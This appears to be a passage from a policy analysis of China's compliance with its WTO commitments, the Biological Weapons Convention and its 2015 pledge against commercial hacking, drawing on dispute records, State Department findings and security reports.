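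WTO members may generally tax their exports, and many do, but China promised to abolish its export taxes except on listed products. It also promised that no national or local authority would require foreign companies to hand over their technology in return for permission to import or invest. And it agreed to let market forces set the prices of traded goods and services in every sector, with listed exceptions. *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, by the law professor Weihuan Zhou, describes a related promise that state-owned firms would buy and sell purely on commercial grounds.

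Two lesser-known clauses matter for judging compliance. One requires China to bring local regulations into line with WTO rules, so a city's illegal subsidy puts the country in breach even if Beijing never approved it. The other allows China to enforce only the trade measures it has published.

Other members also won a special right in cases of "dumping", or exporting at an unfairly low price. A government investigating dumping normally compares the export price with the price in the exporter's home market. For Chinese goods, it could use other figures instead of Chinese prices, which made dumping easier to find. This right was due to expire in December 2016, but the United States and the European Union (EU) kept using the method, arguing that only the burden of proof had changed. China brought cases against both but let them lapse before any ruling. CSIS suspects that Beijing expected to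 lose. Zhou studied the negotiating record and concluded that the two sides had agreed on a fixed 15-year term, whether or not China became a market economy.

### Broken rules, disappointed hopes and quiet pressure

People who say China cheats at trade may mean that it broke a rule, did something lawful that other WTO members had not expected, or pressured a country without leaving a record.

A broken rule is the easiest kind of violation to deal with. If China taxes exports of a metal after promising not to, the tax appears in a published regulation, which a WTO panel can compare with the promise.

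Governments' disappointment is mostly about China's economic system. Many expected membership to turn China into a market economy, but it kept a large state sector and official plans for favoured industries. In Zhou's view, the promises on prices and state firms are broad enough for other members to challenge a good deal of state intervention, but they do not oblige China to change its economic model. Some governments may regret the deal, but their regret does not show that China broke it.

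Informal pressure is harder to classify. Zhou cites reports that during a quarrel with Australia, Chinese officials informally told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal. In March 2017, South Korea complained that China was retaliating against South Korean companies over the deployment of an American missile-defence system, but South Korea never filed a formal case. CSIS thinks fear of Chinese retribution probably helps explain why. Secret instructions of this kind would probably violate the 2001 terms, because China promised to enforce only published measures and to let state firms buy on commercial grounds. But a complainant would first have to prove that the instructions existed.

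### What China did when it lost

By October 2021, WTO members had filed 47 cases against China, 156 against the United States and 89 against the EU. The United States and the EU had both joined almost seven years before China. Several members often file cases over the same measure, so Zhou groups the 47 cases against China into 34 disputes.

| Result by October 2021 | Disputes |
| --- | --- |
| The parties settled | 15 |
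| A panel ruled against China, and China acted on the ruling | 12 |
| Litigation continued | 6 |
| The case lapsed | 1 |

China rarely did well when it contested a WTO complaint. Of the 23 cases the United States had filed against it by 2018, ten went to a panel, and CSIS reports that the United States won all ten. This suggests the breaches were real, though Washington chose cases it expected to win.

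China nearly always changed the disputed measure afterwards. It dropped tax rebates that favoured domestic chipmakers, export subsidies for "famous brands", and subsidies for wind-power companies that used Chinese parts. The results of two settlements, over textiles and sugar, are less clear because there is no detailed record of what China changed.

The main exception was film. Chinese officials had long considered state control over imports of books, recordings and films essential to censorship, and the United States had challenged that control. China opened up the right to import most of these goods but kept its restrictions on films. It compensated the United States by giving American films more access to its market, and did not have to relax its censorship.

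Zhou calls China's compliance with WTO rulings impressive, and better than that of the other major members. *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019), from the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, also says that China did a reasonably good job of obeying rulings, but treats its compliance with WTO rules in general as a separate question. Timothy Webster wrote in *Paper Compliance* (2013) that the record looked strong and that China had reformed its legal system to accommodate the WTO. But he argued that these efforts amounted to compliance on paper, because a change in the law does not guarantee a change in practice.

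Webster and Zhou differ less than this suggests. Zhou's *Fifteen Years On* called China's response to rulings on trade in goods timely and satisfactory, but also warned that other countries needed to keep watching how officials applied the amended rules. For instance, China formally opened the right to import books, but it is still unclear whether officials judge applications by the published criteria or at their own discretion.

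Even full compliance can come too late to help the companies that complained. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) describes a 25 per cent charge that China imposed on car parts imported as kits for a complete vehicle, when the normal tariff on parts was 10 per cent. The WTO adopted a ruling against the charge in January 2009, and China repealed it by the end of August. The process took about three and a half years, and by then China had the world's second-largest car industry by output. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so China owed nothing for the years of protection, and a government that expects to lose can still gain by defending a case slowly.

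China's own anti-dumping duties have often lasted longer. When China loses a case over them, it usually reopens its investigation and keeps the duty in place meanwhile. Its duties on American chicken began in 2010 and ended only in February 2018. Zhou points out that these loopholes are open to every member, and that the United States and the EU have used them more often than China has.

Most of this record also dates from a time when the WTO had a working appeals court, the Appellate Body. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the court has had too few to issue rulings. It still could not hear appeals in September 2026, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A government that loses can now leave the case unresolved by appealing it. The United States and the EU did this first, and China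 followed in a case it had brought over American restrictions on solar panels. China has also joined a temporary system in which some members arbitrate each other's appeals, but Zhou expects China to have less and less reason to obey rulings if other large members do not. Henry Gao argues in *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO* that Beijing once saw membership as a symbol of its wish to join the world economy, and has since become alienated from the organization.

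### Rare earths and bank cards

Two cases that China lost show the difference between full compliance and compliance on paper. The first concerned rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices. China taxed and limited exports of these metals, which made them scarcer and more expensive for foreign manufacturers. According to *China in the WTO Dock* (Blustein, 2017), the allegation was that China's control over the supply gave it an unfair competitive advantage.

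The United States, the EU and Japan brought cases. China said it was conserving a limited resource and protecting the environment, but the WTO's judges held that its accession terms did not allow this defence for export taxes. Zhou considers that reading unreasonably rigid. China complied anyway, abolishing the quotas on 1 January 2015 and the taxes on 1 May, according to Law360's *Is China Compliant With Its Export Restraint Obligations?* (2015). The ruling had a practical effect, because foreign buyers no longer had to pay the tax or compete for a share of the quota. China may not have given up much by complying, since Zhou notes that the change suited Beijing's own plans for the industry.

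China was slower to apply the principle to other raw materials. In 2016 the United States and the EU challenged similar restrictions on materials that earlier rulings had not covered, including antimony, indium and tin. China removed these restrictions quickly after the challenge, but it could have done so without waiting for a complaint.

*U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says that China imposed export controls on critical minerals and rare-earth magnets in 2025 to gain leverage over the United States. Foreign manufacturers again depend on Chinese officials for their supplies, a dependence the complainants had wanted to end. But the controls do not show that China's earlier compliance was fake, because export licensing is a different instrument from a tax or a quota, and WTO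 rules contain an exception for national security.

The bank card case turned out worse for the winning side. China allowed only UnionPay, a state-owned network, to process card payments in yuan, which kept Visa and Mastercard out of most of the domestic market. A WTO panel found in July 2012 that this broke WTO rules. Electronic Payments International reported that the panel rejected a wider American claim that UnionPay had a monopoly over all card transactions. The Chinese commerce ministry stressed that part of the ruling and said the market was already very open. China did not appeal.

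In 2014 China's cabinet announced that it would open the market to foreign networks, but the central bank did not approve Mastercard, American Express and others to set up bank card operations until early 2020, more than seven years after the ruling. Zhou lists the case as implemented because China revised its regulations. That is correct in a narrow legal sense, but for years foreign companies got little from the revision. Any regulator would want to check payment networks carefully because they handle sensitive data, but companies that already operated in most of the world should not have needed years of checks. Local disobedience can't explain the delay either, because the central bank controlled the approvals. Beijing most likely wanted to give UnionPay more time without foreign competition.

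### Why subsidies and state firms fit the rules badly

WTO rules define a subsidy as financial help from a government or "public body" that benefits the recipient. They ban subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. Members can challenge other subsidies that favour particular firms or industries and harm foreign competitors.

These definitions work well for a cash grant, but much Chinese support is harder to identify. Suppose a steelmaker borrows cheaply from a state bank, buys cheap electricity from a state utility and gets land from the city at a discount. To challenge the loan, a foreign government has to show that the bank was acting as a public body and that a commercial lender would have charged more. If the state owns most of the large banks, there may be no independent interest rate for comparison.

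China's accession terms help investigators abroad a little by allowing them to use figures from outside China in some circumstances. Zhou adds that these investigators have been able to classify Chinese state banks and state-owned companies as public bodies. Getting information is a bigger problem. China claimed to have reported its subsidies in full in 2019, but in 2021 the WTO's staff still found the information strikingly inadequate.

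Beijing can also favour domestic firms without giving them money. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) lists antitrust cases, technical standards, market approvals and public procurement among the tools Beijing uses. Many governments set standards and buy goods in ways that help their own companies. The complaint against China is that it combines these tools in pursuit of industrial plans, some of which set targets for replacing foreign firms once Chinese ones have learned to compete. WTO cases against individual measures do not address that overall strategy very well.

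Zhou thinks other governments give up on the rules too easily. He argues that most Chinese industrial subsidies take ordinary forms and that successful cases have removed many of them. When he was writing, no member had brought a case under the clauses on market prices and commercial decisions by state firms, although those clauses were written with China in mind. Members may have held back because the clauses are vague. The Chinese trade scholar Tu Xinquan told CSIS that some of China's commitments are "not so clear-cut – not like tariff reductions". A government might spend years on such a case and win only a narrow ruling.

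Winning a subsidy case against China also does not stop it from introducing a similar subsidy later. After China removed export subsidies for cars and car parts, its national and local governments gave massive support to electric vehicles. Zhou, who generally views China's record favourably, expects it to keep putting domestic goals ahead of WTO rules, and to break the rules when it thinks that necessary.

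### Washington's charges and Beijing's replies

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has reported to Congress on China's WTO compliance every year since China joined. The latest edition, *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), appeared in March and covers compliance with WTO rules separately from the adoption of market principles. Its long list of concerns includes state firms, technology transfer, excess factory capacity and export restraints. Films and electronic payments are still on the list, more than a decade after the United States won its cases about them.

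In October 2026 a senior American trade official accused Beijing of targeting entire industries for global dominance while keeping a non-market economy, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). This is mainly a complaint about China's economic system. *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes an earlier USTR report that called China's compliance record "poor" but attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to the daily effects of a state-led economy rather than to periodic breaches of the rules. If that is right, full compliance by China would solve only a small part of Washington's problem.

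USTR advocates for American exporters and criticizes the WTO when the United States loses. In January 2026 a panel ruled against American energy tax credits, and USTR (2026) replied that existing WTO rules were inadequate to deal with excess capacity. Its reports are therefore more useful as a guide to which Chinese policies hurt American companies than as a neutral count of violations.

Chinese replies have their own weaknesses. The China Chamber of International Commerce told American officials that China had kept its WTO commitments and that dispute cases were irrelevant as evidence to the contrary, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Chinese business rep*. A ruling against China is direct evidence that it broke a rule, even if it later corrected the violation, though a complaint proves nothing until a panel has ruled on it. Beijing also publishes criticism of American compliance, which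 does not answer the charges against China.

The academic studies are a better guide than either government. They find that China breaks WTO rules, usually complies when it loses a case, and gives up as little as the ruling allows. They contain much less about practices that nobody has challenged before a WTO panel. Evidence on those comes mainly from foreign companies and governments with an interest in the outcome.

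### Purchase promises and rare-earth licences

China has also made trade promises to Washington alone, and no neutral panel decides whether it has kept them. In the best known, the Phase One deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of exports from the United States over two years, but it missed that target.

The target was extremely ambitious, implying an average increase of $100 billion a year. By comparison, The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* puts total US exports to China in 2025 at $106.3 billion, a figure that probably excludes services. The pandemic also disrupted trade and travel for much of 2020 and 2021. These are good reasons to expect a shortfall, but Beijing signed the deal voluntarily, and only the pandemic was unexpected.

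The purchase target was also in tension with China's 2001 promise to the WTO that its state firms would make commercial decisions. A government can guarantee such purchases only by steering importers towards American suppliers, even when another country offers a better price. Washington was therefore relying on the state direction of Chinese trade that it had objected to for years.

Other parts of Phase One resembled ordinary trade law, including more detailed rules against forced technology transfer. A Chinese law that took effect in 2020 also forbids officials to force foreign investors to hand over technology. Outsiders can confirm that the law exists, but they can't easily see what an official tells a company in a private meeting about its licence. The deal did little about subsidies. In its February 2022 annual report, USTR said Phase One had failed to address the agency's fundamental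 concerns about Chinese industrial policy, according to Taipei Times (2022). In March 2026, USTR was still investigating whether China had complied with the deal, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026).

In late 2025, after another round of tariffs and retaliation, China promised to buy more American soybeans and to ease its controls on rare earths. The soybean promise is easy to check because both countries record shipments through their ports. The promise to ease export controls is much looser, because if China still requires licences, officials can approve them slowly, or for small quantities, without formally refusing any.

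By August 2026, American pressure on China to ease its rare-earth controls had produced "limited results", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Service cites this as a sign that the Trump administration is reluctant to push China hard, because the two economies depend on each other and China tends to retaliate. Beijing therefore has little to fear from moving slowly. The May 2026 summit extended a fragile truce but produced no comprehensive trade deal, according to CFR's *The Contentious U.S.-China Trade Relationship*, though the two governments agreed to set up boards on trade and investment.

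China also tracks American promises. In July, after Washington imposed a new 12.5 per cent tariff, China's commerce ministry said American negotiators had clearly committed to cap such replacement tariffs at 20 per cent, according to Global Times' *China opposes US tariffs under 'forced labor' pretext* (2026). By that account the United States was still within its limit, although China objected to the tariff itself.

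### How much of this was central policy?

Most of the conduct that WTO panels ruled against was central government policy. Ministries published the export quotas, taxes and restrictions on foreign companies, and the state defended them as lawful. The gains went to industries that Beijing openly wanted to help. Weak enforcement of central rules can't explain a quota that the central government itself announced each year.

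China usually continues central policies after foreigners object to them, but it generally stopped these practices once it had lost a WTO case. A formal ruling seems to have influenced Beijing in a way that ordinary criticism often does not. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, have never made a formal finding against China over HFC-23. But the WTO cases do not show that China would obey a ruling even at great sacrifice. In several of them, compliance fitted China's own reform plans, and in others China had already benefited from years of protection. This fits Downs and colleagues' view that states mostly comply when it requires little sacrifice.

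Enforcement gaps probably explain some local subsidies, given Tan's evidence that provinces and cities did not follow Beijing's turn towards market rules. Beijing can plausibly say it did not order every breach, though China remains legally responsible. This excuse is weaker when cities subsidize an industry that Beijing has told them to promote in its national plans, such as electric cars.

The bank card delay looks more deliberate. China publicly changed the rule but kept foreign networks out for years by withholding approvals that the central government controlled. It did not have to lie, since everyone could see that no foreign network had permission. The delay was central policy, but Beijing avoided openly defending it.

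Phase One is harder to classify. The central government made the promise, and trade statistics showed the shortfall, so nothing was concealed. But the purchases depended on demand, prices and thousands of businesses as well as on Beijing's wishes, and nobody outside the government knows how hard it tried.

Deliberate evasion is most plausible for informal boycotts and forced technology transfer, where officials may have given secret orders they knew would violate the accession terms. Reports of such pressure are credible, but proof is scarce, partly because the companies that could provide it often need the same officials' permission to stay in business.

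## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons programmes but has no inspectors to look for them, and such a programme would be secret from the start. Compliance is therefore harder to check than in most of the trade cases China lost, where the disputed measure appeared in a published regulation. American officials have questioned China's compliance with the convention since 1993. The Chinese government says it has never had a biological weapons programme, and there is little public evidence to show who is right.

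### What the convention bans

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. China took no part in negotiating it, largely because its leaders distrusted the superpowers' arms control efforts, according to *China Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. But China had strong reasons to want a ban. Japanese biological attacks between 1937 and 1945 may have killed more than 250,000 Chinese civilians. China joined in November 1984, with the reservation that the treaty would stop binding it towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies did not observe it.

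Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to spread such agents in war. Article II requires them to destroy whatever they already have, or convert it to peaceful use.

Under the convention, whether research is legal depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory that develops a plague vaccine has to grow plague bacteria, and an army that wants an antidote to a toxin needs some of the toxin to test it on. The convention sets no numerical limit on such stocks, so an inspector who found a freezer full of anthrax would still have to ask what it was for. In its 2025 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department wrote that it still had difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's legal health and defence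 research from work that the convention prohibits.

Commercial products raise the same problem. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known and a popular wrinkle treatment. NTI's *China Biological Chronology* (2013) describes a 2010 study that identified 20 Chinese suppliers of counterfeit botulinum products, some of whom might have had access to the real toxin.

### Why there are no inspectors

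Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention can arrive at a site at short notice. The biological convention has no binding rules on declarations or verification, according to slides from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Its members tried to fix this in the 1990s by negotiating an additional treaty, called a protocol. The draft required countries to declare facilities that could serve both civilian and military purposes, and provided for routine visits and short-notice investigations.

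The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put its defence research and its companies' secrets at risk. According to NTI, China also objected, joining Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in complaining that the text promoted discriminatory export controls. The American decision ended the negotiations, so China never had to decide whether to let foreign visitors into its laboratories.

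Other countries can't easily make up for the lack of inspectors with remote measurements like those they used for CFC-11. A weapons laboratory may be small and emit nothing that a station in South Korea could detect. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's official depositaries while it hid the programme that R Street cites.

### What members declare each year

Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, biodefence research, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past offensive programmes. The commitment is political, so filing an incomplete form does not break the treaty. A little over 110 of the 186 members, or about 60 per cent, filed in 2024.

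China has filed declarations every year since 1989, a better record than most members have. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists the subjects China's declarations cover, but not what China reported on each. Members choose whether to publish their declarations. The United States publishes its own, but readers outside government mostly have to rely on American descriptions of China's.

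According to those descriptions, China has never mentioned an offensive programme in its declarations and leaves out military research on marine toxins. Russia also files every year, but reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. Iran has filed only twice since 2011, both times incompletely, and North Korea has not filed since 1990, when it said it had nothing to report. China's regular filing shows that it takes the procedure seriously, but does not show that its declarations are accurate.

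### How the American findings have changed

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) distinguishes a "violation", where the United States has decided that a state broke its obligations, from a "concern", where it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The annual reports' findings about China's current activities have moved from violation to no established breach, and then to concern.

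| Report | Finding about China's activities at the time |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | China "maintains some elements of an offensive BW capability in violation" of the convention (BW means biological weapons) |
| 2010 | No claim of a current offensive programme |
| 2011 and 2014 | The information "did not establish" that China was doing anything the convention prohibits |
| 2021 | China "engaged in activities with dual-use applications, which raise concerns" |
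| 2022 | China "continued to engage" in them |
| 2023 | The activities have "potential BW applications" and raise concerns |
| 2024 | They include "possible development of toxins for military purposes" |
| 2025 | China "previously engaged" in such activities, including "research of toxins for potential military purposes" |

The State Department's 2005 accusation was about as strong as these findings get. Paula DeSutter, the official in charge of verification, repeated it in September 2006 to a commission that advises Congress, and China's foreign ministry rejected it the next day. By 2010 the department had dropped it without publicly explaining why. Better intelligence, a stricter standard of proof or a change of president could each account for that. Whatever the reason, a government that only wanted to discredit China would probably not have withdrawn its most damaging charge.

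Small changes in later wording are harder to interpret. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the 2021 report had dropped the word "potential" from its description of China's activities, and took this as a sign of new intelligence. The 2023 report restored the word but attached it to a more alarming phrase, "BW applications". Readers without access to the intelligence can't tell whether such edits reflect new information or just a change of drafter.

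Much of the recent concern is about marine toxins, which are poisons from shellfish, fish and other sea life. They cause food poisoning, so there are good medical reasons to study them, and an army might want protection against them. The U.S. State Department (2023) wrote that China's declarations left out research on marine and animal toxins at military institutions. The U.S. State Department (2024) wrote that the Chinese military's research organizations were conducting and directing marine toxin research. In 2025, the department changed its description of the research from "possible development" to "research", which sounds milder. The 2025 finding is also in the past tense, but the analysis below it describes toxin work at military medical institutions during 2024, so the department does not seem to have concluded that the work had stopped.

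The department also added a sentence on artificial intelligence to the 2025 report, judging that China was probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times (2025) made a much stronger claim, reporting that the Chinese military "is using" AI as part of the effort. It is safer to cite the original text of American findings against China, because people often exaggerate accusations when they repeat them. No 2026 edition of the report seems to have appeared.

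None of these findings depends on the origin of COVID-19. The U.S. State Department said in 2023 that unresolved questions about the pandemic's origins did not present a compliance issue. It also cited U.S. intelligence agencies' judgment that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

### The alleged programme of the Cold War

The State Department is much more confident about the past. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and that China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the agents of anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. It has no information showing that China destroyed what was left of the programme, and says it cannot determine whether China met its duty to do so.

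China joined the convention in 1984. Any biological weapons it made before then would not have broken the convention, as long as it later got rid of them, but a programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have broken it for several years. As the Washington Times (2022) reported it, that year's finding was that offensive work continued until 1987, which would mean about three years of violation.

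The 2025 text says that production took place at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972", but the same passage also gives the correct date of 1984. If production ended before 1972, the department has not explained what the programme consisted of during its last 15 years or so. It might have been research or stored weapons, since the American definition of a programme includes keeping biological agents for possible use as weapons. The public report gives no evidence for any of the dates.

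The department makes a firm finding against Russia but no comparable claim about China today. It assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is in violation of Articles I and II. It names a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, describes multi-million-dollar renovations there and notes that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. It also finds North Korea in violation.

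In 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of having a biological weapons programme, and in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed. China has made no such admission. The Soviet case is a good reason not to dismiss American accusations just because the evidence is secret, but American intelligence has also been badly wrong about biological weapons, most famously in Iraq in 2003.

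### China's denial and its support for inspections

China denies the allegation and says it has never had an active biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. In 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman called the American charges "as absurd as the thief calling others thieves" and blamed the United States alone for blocking the protocol (China Daily, 2020). In 2023 another spokesman, Wang Wenbin, urged Washington to answer other countries' concerns about American compliance (Global Times, 2023). Neither reply lets outsiders check what Chinese laboratories have done.

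When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it had once had a small offensive chemical programme and had dismantled it. That convention requires such declarations, and inspectors check them. China has declared no biological programme, which may be because it never had one or because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check.

China officially supports biological inspections. The arms control white paper that its Foreign Ministry published in November 2025 claims that China "always fully and rigorously fulfills" its obligations under the biological convention, and calls for a legally binding protocol with an effective way to verify compliance. A month earlier, Chinese Ambassador Shen Jian told the UN that verification was the best means of ensuring compliance and building trust (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic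 Debate*). China has also submitted a working paper on verification to the convention's other members.

China's support for a verification protocol deserves some weight, because a government with a secret weapons programme would be taking a risk by asking for inspectors. So does China's claim in the white paper that it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, which suggests that it can tolerate foreign inspectors at its factories. But supporting a protocol carries little risk while other countries seem likely to block it. China also supported verification in principle in 2000, then objected to the draft that emerged in 2001. A proposal specifying what inspectors could see at China's military medical institutes would be much stronger evidence.

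China could also offer some reassurance without waiting for a treaty. It could publish its yearly declarations, explain its marine toxin research or invite foreign scientists to visit the laboratories involved. The United States could make similar offers about its own biodefence work, which might make it easier for Beijing to agree.

### Cancelled meetings and slow talks

American and Chinese officials had planned to discuss these concerns by video in 2020, but China postponed the meeting for unspecified technical reasons. This became public in April 2021, when The Washington Times reported that Chinese officials had failed to show up and that Beijing had refused such talks for the first time in four years. The two sides proposed a new date in early 2022, but China cancelled again.

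Two cancellations over about two years, with no new date by the end of 2022, look much more like avoidance than technical trouble with a video call. But relations with Washington were terrible at the time, and China may have been avoiding an accusation it considered insulting rather than protecting a secret. The two governments discussed compliance again in Washington in November 2023, when the Americans also asked China not to spread false claims about US biological programmes abroad.

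The wider talks on strengthening the convention have also moved slowly. In 2022 the members set up a working group to cover seven subjects, including verification, and it is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The group had only five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations had made progress on a body to review new science, but remained divided over how freely countries should be able to trade biological materials and technology. China has long argued for freer trade, and similar complaints about export controls motivated its objection in 2001. The group's final session was due to open in Geneva on 7 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

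Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees an opportunity in the renewed interest in verification, including methods that use AI. Her *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025) noted that the convention still had no formal verification mechanism half a century after it took effect. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* is more cautious and warns that attackers could alter the same algorithms to defeat monitoring. AI might help inspectors sort through scientific papers or purchasing records, but it can't tell them much about a laboratory whose data they have never seen.

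Unofficial contacts have gone better. In February 2026, NTI and its Chinese partner in these discussions, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), reported "significant agreement" between American and Chinese experts about biological risks (NTI and CACDA, 2026). Their first recommendation was to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing biology. Both governments already want that, so cooperation on it would be little evidence of what either does in its own military laboratories.

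### What independent experts make of the charges

*The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published in 2020 by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, argued that the Trump administration was using the compliance report to justify leaving treaties while offering little evidence and putting the details in a classified annex. Its examples concern nuclear and missile agreements, including American suspicions about Chinese nuclear tests, but the biological section of the 2025 report also offers little evidence. It does not name any of the Chinese institutes doing toxin research, describe an experiment or cite a document.

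NTI's overview, which covers events up to about 2015, takes a middle position. It found that China had the technology to mass-produce traditional biological weapons, but pointed out that a modern medical research industry would look much the same. NTI considered exports of dual-use goods to countries such as Iran and North Korea perhaps a greater concern.

Weak enforcement explains those exports much better than it would explain a secret military programme. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, told a senator about reports that Chinese entities had sent dual-use items to the Iranian government. China then tightened its rules, adopting a control list in 2002 that fully matched that of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate such controls, and adding 14 items in 2006. NTI nevertheless judged that the enforcement agencies were short of staff and money, and that many top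 leaders lacked the will to act against companies with political connections. That lack of will makes the problem closer to a tolerated breach than a simple lack of capacity.

### Applying the six questions

The same test gives different answers for the alleged Cold War programme and the recent toxin research.

| Question | Alleged programme, up to the late 1980s | Recent military toxin research |
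| --- | --- | --- |
| What exactly did the text require? | No offensive programme after 1984, and destruction of anything left over | No research for offensive purposes, though defensive research is legal |
| Who gained? | The armed forces, if it existed | The armed forces, though a better antidote could also help civilians |
| Could Beijing have seen the breach with the means it had? | Yes, if it existed | Yes, if the research was offensive, because military institutes did it |
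| Were official reports false? | Yes, if it existed | Unknown. They may have left out work that they should have included |
| What happened after exposure? | Beijing denied it | Beijing denied any breach, cancelled two meetings and later talked |
| Did the conduct return? | Unknown | Unknown |

Much of this section is conditional because public sources aren't enough to establish whether China breached the convention, which is still disputed. In the CFC-11 case, scientists first showed that somebody was making the gas, and the argument then moved on to what Beijing knew.

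If the American account of the past is right, the best explanation is deliberate evasion. China would have joined the treaty while running a programme that violated it, and would have hidden that programme from other members ever since. The State Department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a country's leadership has approved, so a rogue laboratory would not qualify. Lieberthal's caution about applying the fragmented model to the military also supports this explanation. If China's account is right, there was no breach. The United States has repeated its charge under presidents of both parties, which makes it hard to dismiss as one administration's invention, but the later reports may all rest on the same old intelligence.

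The toxin research is much more ambiguous. Chinese officers could be developing a weapon, or they could be doing legal defensive research and leaving it out of the declarations, which would break a political commitment but not the treaty. Armies often keep biodefence work secret because it reveals which attacks they could not withstand. Laboratory plans, the quantities of toxin produced and any tests of ways to spread it would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but none of that is public.

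## Informal pledges on hacking, missile exports and nuclear testing

China's promises on commercial hacking, missile exports and nuclear testing rest mainly on its word, as do its understandings with Washington on AI. No inspectors check whether China keeps these promises, so outsiders have had to judge its conduct from intelligence, criminal investigations and faint seismic signals.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

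In September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The fuller wording, which Conventus Law (2015) quotes, includes trade secrets and other confidential business information, but covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help concerning malicious cyber activity and to set up a high-level dialogue, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*.

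The pledge allowed ordinary spying. Chinese state hackers can steal the design of a navigation system to help the air force guide missiles without breaking the promise, but they break it if they steal the same files to help a Chinese manufacturer. The ban on commercial theft is clear enough that some thefts would definitely violate it, but to prove a violation the United States has to find out who the hackers worked for and what they meant to do with the files.

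The best early evidence is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The report counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, including 182 into networks in the United States. More than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures seem to count a long intrusion in every month it lasted, so the drop may partly reflect shorter intrusions.

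The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. In June 2016, security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

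Even so, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Others broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye saw no theft there. FireEye said it was hard to tell commercial from military spying in such cases without knowing who used the data.

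American officials later concluded that the thefts had resumed, or had never really stopped. In 2017 the Justice Department charged three men from a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking several firms, including the navigation company Trimble in early 2016. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering the hacking. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they worked alongside the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The men had allegedly broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems to reach those firms. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusation, and neither man has stood trial.

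### Why the hacking fell and came back

One explanation for the drop in hacking is that Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and stopping officers from using state resources for private gain. Military hackers who had sold their services on the side would have had to stop, regardless of what Xi promised Obama. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2013, fits the timing better than the reorganization does. The new military branch that took over cyber operations dates from 31 December 2015, and Lawfare notes that FireEye's monthly count had already fallen below ten that autumn.

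American pressure could also explain the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, its first such case against employees of a foreign state, and the decline began within months. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials credited their own measures. Reports that Washington was preparing sanctions appeared shortly before Xi's visit and may explain the further drop at that time. FireEye thought both the reforms and the pressure had contributed.

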